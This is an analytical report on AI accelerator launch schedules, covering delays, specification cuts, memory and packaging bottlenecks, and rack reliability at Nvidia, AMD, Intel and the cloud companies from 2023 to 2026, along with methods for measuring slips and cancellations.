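The lost time was expensive. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of one rack at about $3.9 million for a large cloud company, including networking and storage. The 50,000 GPUs that Microsoft planned for Phoenix would fill nearly 700 racks, which would cost about $2.7 billion. If Microsoft spread that cost over four years, each idle month would waste about $56 million. This helps explain why OpenAI preferred older GPUs that it could use immediately.

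But a rack didn't have to be fully reliable to be worth buying. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100 over its life. In Nvidia's June 2025 benchmark results, it was 2.6 times as fast at training. At those ratios, the GB200 would give more training per dollar if it ran for at least 62% (1.6/2.6) as many hours as an H100. Nvidia's benchmark presumably overstates the GB200's advantage, and the calculation leaves out the engineers' time. Still, customers could tolerate quite a lot of downtime, which may be why they kept buying the racks while complaining about them.

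### GB300 and the return to the Bianca board

Nvidia planned to release the GB300 only about six months after the GB200. The GB300 uses an upgraded GPU called Blackwell Ultra, or B300. Compared with the B200, it has 50% more memory and 50% more computing power for the low-precision arithmetic used to run trained models.

Nvidia had also planned to change the circuit board. The GB200 uses a board called Bianca, which carries two GPUs and one Grace processor. Its replacement, Cordelia, would have let technicians replace individual GPUs. But two suppliers told the *Financial Times* that they had trouble installing Cordelia, and Nvidia went back to Bianca. TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues* described the return to Bianca as a way to deploy the racks faster.

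Tom's Hardware noted that the change would prevent customers from replacing individual GPUs. When one fails, a technician presumably has to swap the whole board, including a second GPU and a processor that may both still work. Nvidia also postponed SOCAMM, a new type of memory module it had planned for the GB300. Customers therefore got the GB300 on time but without some of its intended features.

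With Bianca, the GB300 could use the same rack as the GB200. In May, Kress described it as a drop-in design with the same size and electrical and mechanical specifications. Server makers could keep their production lines and reuse the cooling and cabling fixes they had developed over the winter. Like the V100 and A100, the GB300 put a new chip into hardware that suppliers already knew how to build.

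The first samples reached large cloud companies in early May 2025, and production shipments began before the end of July. Server makers converted their factories in late July and early August. By 27 August they were producing about 1,000 racks a week again, according to NVIDIA. The GB200 had taken about six months from its first deliveries to reach a similar rate.

Factories lost some output during the rack transition, although Nvidia called it "seamless" and it was probably close to that for customers. In *Nvidia's server rack transition delays revenue growth*, Lee and Hsiao reported a slowdown in July and August and expected growth to resume in September. Nvidia's statement that production was "back at full speed" also implies that it had fallen.

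Chip sales ran ahead of racks again during this change. Kress said that Blackwell Ultra had brought in tens of billions of dollars in the quarter that ended in late July, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps half of all Blackwell revenue, or about $14 billion. Factories were just converting to GB300 racks when that quarter ended, so unless Kress was speaking loosely, Nvidia must have sold many of those GPUs before the racks for them existed. The wait was short this time because the racks worked. In the next quarter, Blackwell Ultra's share of Blackwell revenue rose to two thirds.

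The GB300 kept the copper backplane that operators were still complaining about in August, so customers could expect some of the same link faults. Nvidia still planned to use the new Cordelia board in its next generation, Rubin, so suppliers would have to learn to install it along with a new GPU.

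## 2025 to 2026: Nvidia's Rubin and the yearly release schedule

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was due in the second half of 2026 under a new yearly release schedule. Nvidia began shipping it on time in August, and by 25 October it had brought in about $20 billion. That month, Nvidia lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth and link speed below the figures it had announced at the start of the year.

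### A new product every year

Nvidia's main data-centre designs used to come two or three years apart: the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Huang announced that Nvidia would move to a yearly schedule, with an upgraded Blackwell in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. In March 2025 he narrowed the dates for Rubin and Rubin Ultra to the second half of 2026 and of 2027, and added another generation, Feynman, for 2028.

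| Product | Promised for | Main changes from the product before |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | Upgraded GPU with more memory |
| Vera Rubin | Second half of 2026 | New GPU, new processor (Vera), HBM4 memory, faster links |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Four-die package, new rack (Kyber) |
| Feynman | 2028 | New GPU design |

Completely new designs still come only every two years, with an upgrade in between. Nvidia also planned to spread out the risky changes. Vera Rubin would introduce new chips in a familiar kind of rack. The new package and rack would come with Rubin Ultra, which would use a familiar design.

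Even so, a yearly schedule leaves little time to learn from one product before building the next. Rubin's chips were already in the fab in August 2025, before anyone had completed a large training run on Blackwell's GB200 racks. Engineers could still apply lessons from those racks to Rubin's software, cooling and testing, but not to the first version of its chips.

A delay also matters more when new products come out every year. If a product ships three months late and its successor ships on time, the late product loses a quarter of its year as the newest model.

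On its August 2025 earnings call, Nvidia promised only that Rubin would reach volume production the following year. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Confirms Rubin Chips Already In Fab & Ready For Volume Production*, reported the target as the second half of 2026, which matched the March announcement. In November, Nvidia said it could foresee $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin combined from the start of 2025 through the end of 2026 (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The combined figure didn't help forecast Rubin, because Nvidia could reach it by selling more Blackwells if Rubin was late.

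### Why HBM4 was the riskiest part

Most of what Rubin needed was already in production. TSMC had been making other companies' chips on its 3-nanometre processes for years. CoWoS-L packaging, which had caused major problems in 2024, was now routine. The rack was the third generation of the 72-GPU design, with what Nvidia called a mature supply chain. But Nvidia depended on three other companies for HBM4, the new generation of high-bandwidth memory, and no accelerator had yet shipped with it in volume.

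An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, and Rubin has eight stacks. The memory bandwidth of a GPU in bytes per second is

bandwidth = stacks × connections per stack × bits per second per connection / 8

In March 2025 Nvidia announced memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes a second for Rubin, which requires about 6.3 gigabits a second on each connection. By January 2026 it had raised the figure to 22 terabytes a second, or about 10.7 gigabits a second on each connection. The industry standard for HBM4 goes up to 8 gigabits a second, so Nvidia was asking memory makers to run a new product about a third faster than that.

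TrendForce reported in January 2026 that Nvidia had raised its requirement in the third quarter of 2025 to more than 11 gigabits, and that all three memory makers had to revise their designs. TrendForce expected this to delay mass production of HBM4 until at least the end of March. The memory makers then had trouble getting their stacks through Nvidia's validation, and some analysts cut their forecasts of Rubin shipments.

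Validation is slow because a memory stack that works alone may fail beside a GPU. The memory maker sends samples, and engineers mount them in real packages and run them hot and at full speed while counting errors. If a stack makes too many errors, its maker may have to change the memory dies, the base die underneath them or the way they join, then build new stacks and test them again. Nvidia can't shorten this much by spending more, because each round includes months of manufacturing.

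A single slow memory stack can also hold back an otherwise fast package if all eight stacks have to run at the same speed. For example, if each stack has a 95% chance of running at full speed once it is in the package, only about 66% of packages (0.95^8) will reach full speed.

### Suppliers and Huang reject the doubts

By June 2026, some people openly doubted that Rubin would arrive on time. Companies that build Nvidia's servers disagreed and expected the product transition to finish in the second quarter and output to rise from the third, according to Lee (2026), in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*.

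Suppliers have an interest in sounding confident, but they also see orders and delivery dates that outsiders don't. Their accounts of the GB200 racks had turned out to be more accurate than Huang's. Their forecast for Rubin was also specific enough to be checked within three months.

At an event in Tokyo on 15 July, Huang told reporters that claims of manufacturing problems were "not true", according to *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026). The same day, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that he had promised large volumes.

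His denial held up better than the one he gave about Blackwell's racks in November 2024, because production shipments began the month after he made it, in August. Those shipments contradict the reports of a delay, but they don't rule out the reported manufacturing problems. A product can have such problems and still ship on time if the schedule has enough slack or the maker relaxes the specification.

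Huang's January announcement of "full production" may have added to the doubts, because finished racks were still months away. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, Nvidia ramped up Rubin's components only in the spring and sold the first racks to customers in August. There would have been very few finished racks to see in spring 2026, even if everything was going to plan.

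Nvidia's inventory had meanwhile risen to $32 billion by the end of July as the company prepared for the launch, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That was about three times what it held in January 2025, during Blackwell's ramp. A serious fault discovered at this point could have been far more expensive than the one in 2024.

### The first $20 billion

On the August call, Kress said production shipments had started earlier that month, slightly ahead of the fall date Nvidia had given at GTC Taipei. She expected Rubin to provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 25 October and to be the fastest ramp in Nvidia's history.

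Rubin brought in about $20 billion, in line with the $19.9 billion that Tom's Hardware had calculated from Kress's 20% forecast. Nvidia's other data-centre products brought in about $88 billion, well above the roughly $79 billion implied by its total forecast. This suggests that the supply of Rubin was more or less fixed by August, while Nvidia could still supply more Blackwells.

However, Rubin accounted for all of the growth from the previous quarter. Data-centre revenue rose from $89 billion to $107.6 billion, but would have fallen slightly without Rubin.

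*Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius by mid-November. It does not list Amazon, which had planned its own version of the GB200 rack.

Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell had taken. The implied figure of about two months for Grace Blackwell is hard to reconcile with the long wait for its first large training run, unless "production" refers to an earlier milestone. Nvidia was probably counting the time until a company first ran customers' jobs on the new racks.

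The comparison may still be fair if Nvidia measured both products the same way, and there are good reasons for Rubin to be faster. Huang recalled in August that the first 72-GPU rack had forced Nvidia to reinvent its supply chain and rewrite its software. With Rubin, the cloud companies already had liquid cooling, trained technicians and software that could divide work among 72 GPUs.

Nvidia's gross margin also gives some evidence about yield. It fell by 3.3 percentage points in one quarter when Blackwell's packaging fault appeared in 2024. In Rubin's first quarter it fell by only 0.2 points, to 74.8%, which was above Nvidia's forecast range. A yield problem on the scale of 2024 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could still have occurred, since Rubin was less than a fifth of revenue and Nvidia may have recorded some costs earlier.

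Nvidia expected its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, but it attributed the drop to memory prices. Forecasters who watch margins for signs of poor yield now have to account for memory prices too.

### How many Rubins $20 billion buys

Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, as Blackwood noted, but two figures from the August call allow a rough estimate. Nvidia estimated its potential revenue from Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. It also expected a planned 4.25-gigawatt site to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt.

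At those ratios, $20 billion corresponds to half a gigawatt and about 180,000 GPUs, enough for 2,500 racks. The $40 billion includes networking, separate processors and a second kind of accelerator, made with technology from the chip company Groq. The true number was probably higher, because few customers would have bought all of these in the first quarter. If revenue per GPU was half as high, Nvidia sold about 350,000 GPUs.

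A ramp can be the fastest ever in dollars but may not be the fastest in units, since each Rubin costs much more than a Blackwell did. Some of the GPUs may also have sat in factories until racks were available, as in early 2025, although the cloud companies' quick start suggests that the delay was shorter this time.

Supply was well below demand. In August Nvidia forecast that sales would grow about 70% in its next financial year, while its customers' plans implied that sales could double. It expected supply to keep limiting sales until at least January 2028. Kress expected sales growth at the largest cloud companies to pick up only as the supply of Rubin increased. Huang declined to single out one bottleneck and said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. As with the H100 in 2023, this scarcity doesn't show that Nvidia produced less than planned.

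### Slower memory in exchange for more units

In January 2026 Nvidia announced 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU. In October, two months after shipments began, it lowered both figures in its published specifications.

Accepting slower memory increases the number of usable stacks because top speed varies from stack to stack. Suppose the average HBM4 stack can run at 10.5 gigabits a second per connection, and speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. About 37% of stacks will reach the 10.7 gigabits needed for 22 terabytes a second. If the GPU's maker accepts 10 gigabits instead, about 80% will qualify. Bandwidth falls by 7%, to 20.5 terabytes a second, but the number of usable stacks more than doubles.

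The lower requirement applies immediately to existing stacks, including those that failed at the higher speed, while a redesign would take months and might not work. It can also allow a supplier to qualify with memory slightly too slow for the higher requirement, which matters a great deal when memory is the scarcest part.

The same may be true of links. Copper carries electrical signals less well at higher speeds, so some marginal connections pass when the links run more slowly. These connections had been the GB200 rack's main hardware problem.

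How much the customer loses depends on the job. When a language model writes a reply, the GPU has to read much of the model from memory for each step, so 7% less bandwidth can slow the writing by up to 7%. Serving many users at once reduces this loss because each read from memory is shared across more replies. Training depends mostly on the speed of arithmetic, so slow memory affects it less, although slower links can hold it back.

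To compare this with a delay, suppose a maker can ship 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computing in a product's first four quarters, then 4 in every quarter after that. If it ships on time at 93% of the planned speed, it delivers 9.3 units in the first year. If it waits a quarter for full speed, it delivers 6. The late product then gains only 0.28 units a quarter, so it would need almost three more years to catch up. Under a yearly schedule, two newer products would have replaced it by then.

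The maker can also switch to faster memory after launch, which makes delaying the launch even less attractive. It would need a strong reason to wait, such as a contract that guarantees a certain speed.

These calculations explain why Nvidia might have lowered the specification, but they don't prove that HBM4 was the reason. A chipmaker can also reduce memory speed to save power or make a chip more reliable when hot. Still, memory makers had struggled to meet the higher speed all year, so slow HBM4 is the most likely explanation.

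Whether the cut broke a promise also depends on which of Nvidia's targets it is compared with. Memory running at the standard's 8 gigabits would give Rubin 16.4 terabytes a second, well above the 13 that Nvidia announced in March 2025. Customers almost certainly received faster memory than Nvidia first promised, but slower memory than it promised in January 2026. The shortfall could still disrupt the plans of anyone who relied on the higher figure.

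### Rubin Ultra without its four-die package

In March 2025, Nvidia said Rubin Ultra would have four full-size compute dies and 16 stacks of memory in one package, twice as many of each as Rubin. It has since reportedly dropped the four-die package.

Both packaging problems described earlier get worse with size. At a 99% success rate per placement, 90% of packages with two dies and eight stacks would work, but only 82% of packages with four dies and 16 stacks. Larger packages also bend more. If a package curves evenly, the height of the bow grows with the square of its length, so doubling the area while keeping the same shape doubles the bow, but the amount of bow the smallest solder bumps can withstand stays the same.

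Dropping the four-die package doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing capacity Nvidia can produce. If Nvidia starts with 100 good compute dies and the same 99% success rate applies, about 82 end up in working products with four-die packages, compared with about 90 with two-die packages. The main drawback is that the dies are less tightly connected, because data that would have crossed a short silicon bridge now has to leave the package.

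If each Rubin Ultra package has two dies instead of four, it would provide half as much computing, even if the product launches in 2027 as promised. A forecaster who had assumed four dies would have to halve the estimate of total computing for the same number of packages.

### Kyber and its circuit-board midplane

Rubin Ultra's new rack, Kyber, would link 144 GPU packages instead of 72. To fit them in, Nvidia turned the compute trays on their sides, like books on a shelf. It also replaced the copper cables with a midplane, a large circuit board with compute trays plugged into one side and switches into the other.

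(The names are confusing. Nvidia at first counted dies and called the Rubin rack NVL144 and the Kyber rack NVL576. It later went back to counting packages, so the Rubin rack is now the NVL72 and NVL144 refers to Kyber.)

SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would slip from 2027 to 2028 because of the midplane, a circuit board that replaces thousands of cables. The midplane saves space and assembly work, but fast signals fade more quickly in a circuit board than in a good cable. Signals also get distorted where they pass between the board's many layers of wiring.

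The midplane is also harder to repair than cables. A technician can replace a faulty cable, but a broken wire inside a circuit board usually can't be reached, so the maker has to throw away the whole board unless the design includes spare connections. The GB200 rack has 72 cables per GPU, and the same number of connections per GPU would give Kyber 10,368. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault, about 90% of midplanes would have no faults. At 1 in 10,000, only about 35% would.

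Nvidia denied the reported Kyber delay. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported on 7 July that Taiwanese suppliers thought the delay, even if real, was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip schedule. When Huang defended Rubin a week later, Nvidia said "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov pointed out that Huang did not address the Kyber rumour. Nobody mentioned Kyber on the August earnings call either.

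In November Kress repeated that the roadmap was on track. Nvidia still planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, according to Kerravala. It had not announced a change to either date by early December.

These statements could all be true even if SemiAnalysis is right. Nvidia could launch Rubin Ultra on schedule in 2027 in a rack like the current one, and delay only the Kyber rack to 2028. Nvidia did something similar with the GB300, when it kept the old Bianca board to protect the schedule.

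A Kyber delay of this kind would matter most to companies with very large models. They would have to split a model across two racks and send data between them over a slower network, or limit it to 72 GPUs. The number of GPUs sold might hardly change, since suppliers already know how to build the current rack in quantity. The delay would therefore affect forecasts that assume a large jump in performance from the 144-GPU rack much more than forecasts of chip counts.

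Rubin Ultra and Kyber cannot be counted as late yet, because the promised window runs until the end of 2027. The only evidence of a Kyber delay is one research firm's report, which Nvidia has denied. Nvidia's record on such denials is mixed, since it was too optimistic about Blackwell in 2024 but right about Rubin's shipping date in 2026. The technical reason given for the reported delay is plausible, and Nvidia has so far defended its roadmap only in general terms, without publicly committing to Kyber in 2027.

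### Was Rubin on time?

Nvidia shipped Vera Rubin in August 2026, within the second-half window it had publicly promised more than a year ahead. By contrast, it announced the A100 when that chip was already shipping. Rubin reached volume shipment in its first quarter of sales.

The lower specifications partly support the other reading, that Nvidia kept the date by giving up performance or volume. But the original window ran until 31 December, so Nvidia could have started shipping four months later and still kept its first public promise. The slower memory more likely let it ship more units in the autumn, when it had told investors to expect about $20 billion from Rubin.

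It is harder to judge whether Nvidia built fewer units than it had planned, because it had not published a unit target before the trouble with HBM4. It met its August revenue forecast, but that is weak evidence, because shipments had begun by then and the company knew roughly how many units it could build. Analysts cut their forecasts, which suggests that the trouble reduced output somewhat, but Nvidia may never have planned to build as many units as they had first predicted.

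Rubin's slip is therefore zero in a count of delays. An estimate of computing power should use the number of Rubins multiplied by the speed Nvidia published in October, because the January figure is too high. Anyone who combined January's specifications with the early shipment forecasts would probably have overestimated both Rubin's speed and the number shipped, even with the right launch date.

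## 2023 to 2026: AMD, Intel and the cloud companies' own chips

Nvidia's competitors kept most of their public dates between 2023 and 2026, but some of them had problems that Nvidia didn't. Intel launched Gaudi 3 on schedule but couldn't find enough buyers, then withdrew its next accelerator before it reached the market. Microsoft's second AI chip reportedly fell behind after its design changed late and many engineers left. Cloud companies rarely announce precise dates for the chips they make for themselves, so outsiders can easily miss their delays.

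### AMD from the MI300X to the MI350

AMD announced the MI300X in June 2023 and promised to ramp production in the fourth quarter. It launched the chip on 6 December. AMD's data-centre GPU revenue that quarter, including sales of a related chip for a supercomputer, passed $400 million. Because AMD had sold few data-centre GPUs before, the new generation made up more than a tenth of its accelerator revenue almost immediately.

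In June 2024 AMD announced the MI325X, an upgrade with more memory (288 gigabytes of HBM), for the fourth quarter of that year. By October AMD had cut the memory to 256 gigabytes and expected servers from other manufacturers only from the first quarter of 2025. Production started in the fourth quarter as promised, but SemiAnalysis put the first volume shipments in the second quarter of 2025, a slip of three to six months. By then customers could buy Nvidia's B200, which was much faster than the H200, the chip AMD had meant the MI325X to beat.

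AMD first scheduled the next generation, the MI350, for 2025 and later narrowed that to the second half of the year. In February 2025 it moved production shipments up to the middle of the year. They began in June, slightly ahead of the second-half target and on time by the original schedule. But the earlier launch meant that the MI325X was AMD's newest product shipping in volume for only about one quarter, which probably gave customers another reason to skip it.

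### The disputed delay to Helios

AMD took a much bigger risk with Helios, its first rack-scale system, which holds 72 MI455X GPUs from the MI400 series. The company presented Helios in June 2025 and planned to release it in 2026. In November 2025, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that OpenAI would start deploying its first gigawatt of AMD GPUs in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

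Almost everything in AMD's Helios rack was new. AMD was the first company to ship data-centre chips made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and Helios needs two of them, the MI455X GPU and a processor called Venice. The GPU also uses HBM4 and the largest CoWoS-L package yet shipped, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Judging by earlier launches, Helios was a strong candidate for a delay.

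In February 2026 SemiAnalysis reported a delay to AMD's MI400 series. It expected engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026, but no mass production or output for real users until the second quarter of 2027. The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026) quoted the passage and mentioned rumours of overheating. Wccftech's *The Race for the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up* described the delay as almost a year and reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis blamed the 2-nanometre process rather than overheating. The delay is almost a year only if counted from the start of AMD's promised window. Counted from the end of 2026, a ramp in the second quarter of 2027 would be three to six months late.

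AMD denied the report at once. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* quoted Anush Elangovan, AMD's head of software development, as writing "BS. Right on target for H2 2026." Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data-centre business, told a conference call that AMD had dealt with the thermal risk long before, and that he was highly confident of "ramping Helios in high volume" in the second half of the year. This went further than Elangovan's statement, which AMD could have met by shipping a few racks in December.

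In July AMD announced that Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On 3 November Su said that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already had their first racks running. Supermicro began shipping its own Helios systems in early November.

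AMD therefore kept its date for first shipments. It probably reached volume shipment in the third quarter too, but that would not have required many racks. Its data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion includes both GPUs and server processors. If GPUs made up a third of it, for example, a tenth of GPU revenue would be about $280 million. At $4 million a rack, roughly what a large cloud company pays for a GB200 rack, AMD could have reached that with about 70 racks.

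Su said customers were running their latest models and workloads on Helios, which counts against the prediction that racks would produce nothing for real users until 2027. But Reuters described Meta as still testing early systems, according to Park (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute over the ramp, because SemiAnalysis had also expected some production in 2026. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, and AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.4 billion. Only part of that increase will come from Helios, since Venice is ramping too. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so even after the results come out, outsiders may find it hard to judge whether it kept Norrod's promise of high volume.

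### What made Helios hard to build

AMD tried to avoid the faults that had delayed Nvidia's GB200 racks. It had bought ZT Systems, a rack designer, for $4.9 billion. Before the chips existed, engineers tested the cooling with hot plates in their place. They also tested each part, then the finished rack, and how the rack would withstand shipping. They did much of this work in parallel to save time.

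A hot plate produces heat but sends no data, so these early tests could not reveal problems with signals. Shan and colleagues reported such problems in late July, saying that AMD was building racks slowly and struggling to make the copper backplane reliable. They no longer blamed the 2-nanometre process or overheating.

Helios has 10,368 pairs of copper wires in its backplane, twice as many as the GB200 rack. Signals from the MI455X weaken so much that up to 85% of the links need a retimer, a chip that receives a weak signal and sends on a clean copy. This adds more than 550 retimers to each rack, and engineers have to tune them when they bring up the rack. If each retimer has a 99.9% chance of working at the first attempt, all of them will work at the first attempt in only about 58% of racks.

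The trays also contain cables, including 1,728 in the switch trays that connect the backplane to the switch chips. Any of these can fail or come loose during assembly. Nvidia had problems with similar cables in the GB200 and removed them for Rubin, but AMD learned of that change too late to copy it.

AMD also depended on another company for its switches. It had planned to connect its GPUs with UALink, an open standard, but suitable UALink switches weren't ready. Shilov (2026) reported in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that the first systems instead send UALink traffic over Ethernet. Broadcom makes the only Ethernet switch chip that is fast enough. The rack uses only 432 of each switch chip's 512 lanes, but AMD did not have to wait for a better match.

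AMD's design needed less speed from each memory connection than Nvidia's, which made it safer in that respect. The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, compared with Rubin's eight, so it can reach 23.3 terabytes a second with only about 7.6 gigabits a second on each connection. That is within the industry standard and well below the 10.7 gigabits a second that Nvidia asked of its suppliers. AMD raised its announced bandwidth from 19.6 to 23.3 terabytes a second. It now advertises up to 20% more bandwidth than Rubin, which would put Rubin at about 19.4 terabytes a second after Nvidia's October cut.

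AMD dropped one promised feature of the MI455X, up to a terabyte of slower, cheaper memory beside each chip's HBM. Shan and colleagues believe tight memory supply was the reason.

In November AMD added the MI450X, which has the same computing power and bandwidth as the MI455X but 288 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of 432. The same supply of memory can therefore equip 50% more GPUs. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that the chip has eight stacks of memory, but reaching that bandwidth with eight would require 11.4 gigabits a second on each connection, so 12 smaller stacks seem more likely. AMD still sells the MI455X, so it hasn't cut the announced specification. It has given no shipping date for the MI450X, and it expects the MI430X, a chip in the same family for scientific computing, in 2027.

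### Software that arrives after the chip

A new accelerator needs software that divides work among thousands of small processors and moves data between them. Nvidia can reuse much of its Blackwell software on Rubin because the two have similar instruction sets (the basic commands a chip can execute). AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI350 generation, so AMD's engineers must rewrite and retest many programs.

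AMD had planned to start nightly automated tests on the MI455X of two popular open-source programs for running language models by its July event, but it missed that date and moved the target to October, according to Shan and colleagues. They blame a shortage of GPUs inside AMD, whose managers kept moving engineers from one borrowed cluster to another. When chips are scarce, a chipmaker has to choose between selling them and giving them to its own programmers. Selling them raises revenue now but can make the product harder to use later.

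The missed test date doesn't seem to have stopped the first customers. An Anthropic executive said the company used its AI model, Claude, to get its internal software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. In October AMD measured 21,333 tokens (short pieces of text) a second per GPU on the DeepSeek-R1 model, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin. Peddie cautions that AMD ran this test itself and that it measures total output, not how quickly each user gets a reply. The result shows that the software worked well for at least one carefully tuned job. Smaller customers with fewer programmers may have to wait longer.

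### Gaudi 3 and demand that fell short

Low shipments don't always mean that a maker had trouble building a chip. In any quarter,

units shipped = the smaller of (units the maker can supply, units customers order)

For Nvidia since 2023, supply has usually been the smaller number. For Intel's Gaudi 3, it was orders.

Intel announced Gaudi 3 in April 2024, with availability in volume due in the third quarter, and launched it on 24 September. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, had told investors to expect more than $500 million in Gaudi revenue that year. At the end of October he said that Intel would miss the target. Customers had adopted Gaudi more slowly than Intel expected, which he blamed on the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and on software that was too hard to use. The target was modest, equal to about 32,000 Gaudi 3 chips at Intel's list price of $125,000 for a kit of eight.

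AMD lost sales for similar reasons. Microsoft bought the MI300X but skipped both the MI325X and the MI355X, the faster version of the MI350. Shan and colleagues attribute this to poor software and unreliable Samsung memory in the MI300X. A quality problem in one generation can therefore reduce sales of the next two, long after the maker has fixed it. Microsoft has since returned as a Helios customer.

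Most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies and memory stacks, which its recommendation systems team requested. Meta's newer AI laboratory, TBD Lab, has no interest in that version, and Shan and colleagues expect it to prefer Rubin. If Meta then buys fewer AMD chips in 2027, the shortfall could easily be mistaken for a Helios production problem.

The difference matters because sales delayed by a supply problem may be made up later, unlike sales lost to weak demand. Suppose a maker plans to sell 100,000 units a quarter for a year. If supply starts a quarter late, it sells 300,000 that year and may sell the other 100,000 later. If customers want only half as many as planned, it sells 200,000, and better production can't recover the rest.

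Generous terms are one sign of weak demand. Shan and colleagues estimate that the rights to AMD shares granted to OpenAI and Meta could repay about 105% of what the two companies spend on AMD's GPUs, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Nvidia has not needed to offer similar terms. However, AMD agreed to these terms before Helios existed, and by November 2026 Su was describing strong demand and efforts to secure more wafers, packaging and memory, so supply may well have been a tighter limit than demand by then.

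### Falcon Shores and why cancellations count

Falcon Shores, Intel's next data-centre accelerator, never went on sale. Intel announced it in February 2022 as a combined processor and GPU due in 2024. In March 2023 Intel delayed it to 2025 and cancelled Rialto Bridge, the planned successor to Ponte Vecchio. Intel then dropped the processor from the Falcon Shores design, leaving a GPU. In January 2025 it decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip and concentrate on a later rack-scale design, Jaguar Shores. In October 2025 Intel announced another GPU, Crescent Island, with samples due in the second half of 2026.

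Anyone who measures slips only for products that shipped will leave out Falcon Shores, although Intel had already postponed it by a year. Imagine ten announced products, of which six arrive on time, two arrive six months late and two never arrive. The eight that arrive are late by 1.5 months on average, which sounds reliable. But a customer who planned around one of the ten had a 20% chance of never getting it. A better measure is

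share available after t months = products shipped within t months of the announced date / all products announced

Cancelled products stay in the denominator for every value of t. In the example, the share is 60% at the announced date and 80% six months later, and it never reaches 100%.

Leaving out cancellations also removes some of the worst delays, since companies are more likely to cancel a product that is already late. Intel postponed both Knights Hill and Falcon Shores before cancelling them. But the count should include only products that a company had publicly announced. Nvidia's B200A doesn't qualify, because it was known only from analysts and the press.

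### Chips the cloud companies make for themselves

On public dates alone, the accelerators that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI design for themselves look very reliable.

| Chip | First public date | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 (announced November 2023) | On sale December 2024 | None |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Late 2025 (announced December 2024) | On sale December 2025, larger volumes due in early 2026 | None |
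| Google Trillium TPU | Later in 2024 (announced May 2024) | On sale December 2024 | None |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Later in 2025 (announced April 2025) | On sale November 2025 | None |
| Meta's second MTIA | 2024 (confirmed February 2024) | In use by April 2024 | None |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | None before launch | In use January 2026 | Not measurable |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Second half of 2026 (announced October 2025) | Deployment due to start by the end of 2026 | Not yet late |

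However, the announced windows were wide enough that either chip could have been months behind an internal schedule and still have arrived on time. Amazon gave itself 13 months for Trainium2 and launched it with four weeks left. Google put Trillium on general sale on 11 December, less than three weeks before its window closed. Amazon also launches its chips at its annual conference in early December, so the launch date may depend more on the conference than on production. Chips can also go on sale before they are available in volume. Before launching Trainium3, Amazon told investors to expect much larger volumes only in early 2026.

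Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, both due later that year. Meta announced several more MTIA chips in March 2026. The first was already in use, and others were planned through 2027.

Microsoft introduced its first AI chip, the Maia 100, in November 2023. In June 2025 The Information reported that its successor, the Maia 200, known inside Microsoft as Braga, was at least six months behind and that mass production had moved from 2025 to 2026. OpenAI, which would be one of the chip's main users, had asked for new features that made the design unstable in simulation. Microsoft reportedly kept the original deadline anyway, and some teams lost a fifth of their engineers under the pressure.

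Late design changes and staff departures can make each other worse. Adding a feature early takes little extra work, but adding one after engineers have started verifying the design forces them to repeat tests it has already passed. When engineers leave, their replacements have to learn why the design is the way it is before they can safely change it. Neither problem involves the factory, so neither can be predicted from yields or packaging capacity.

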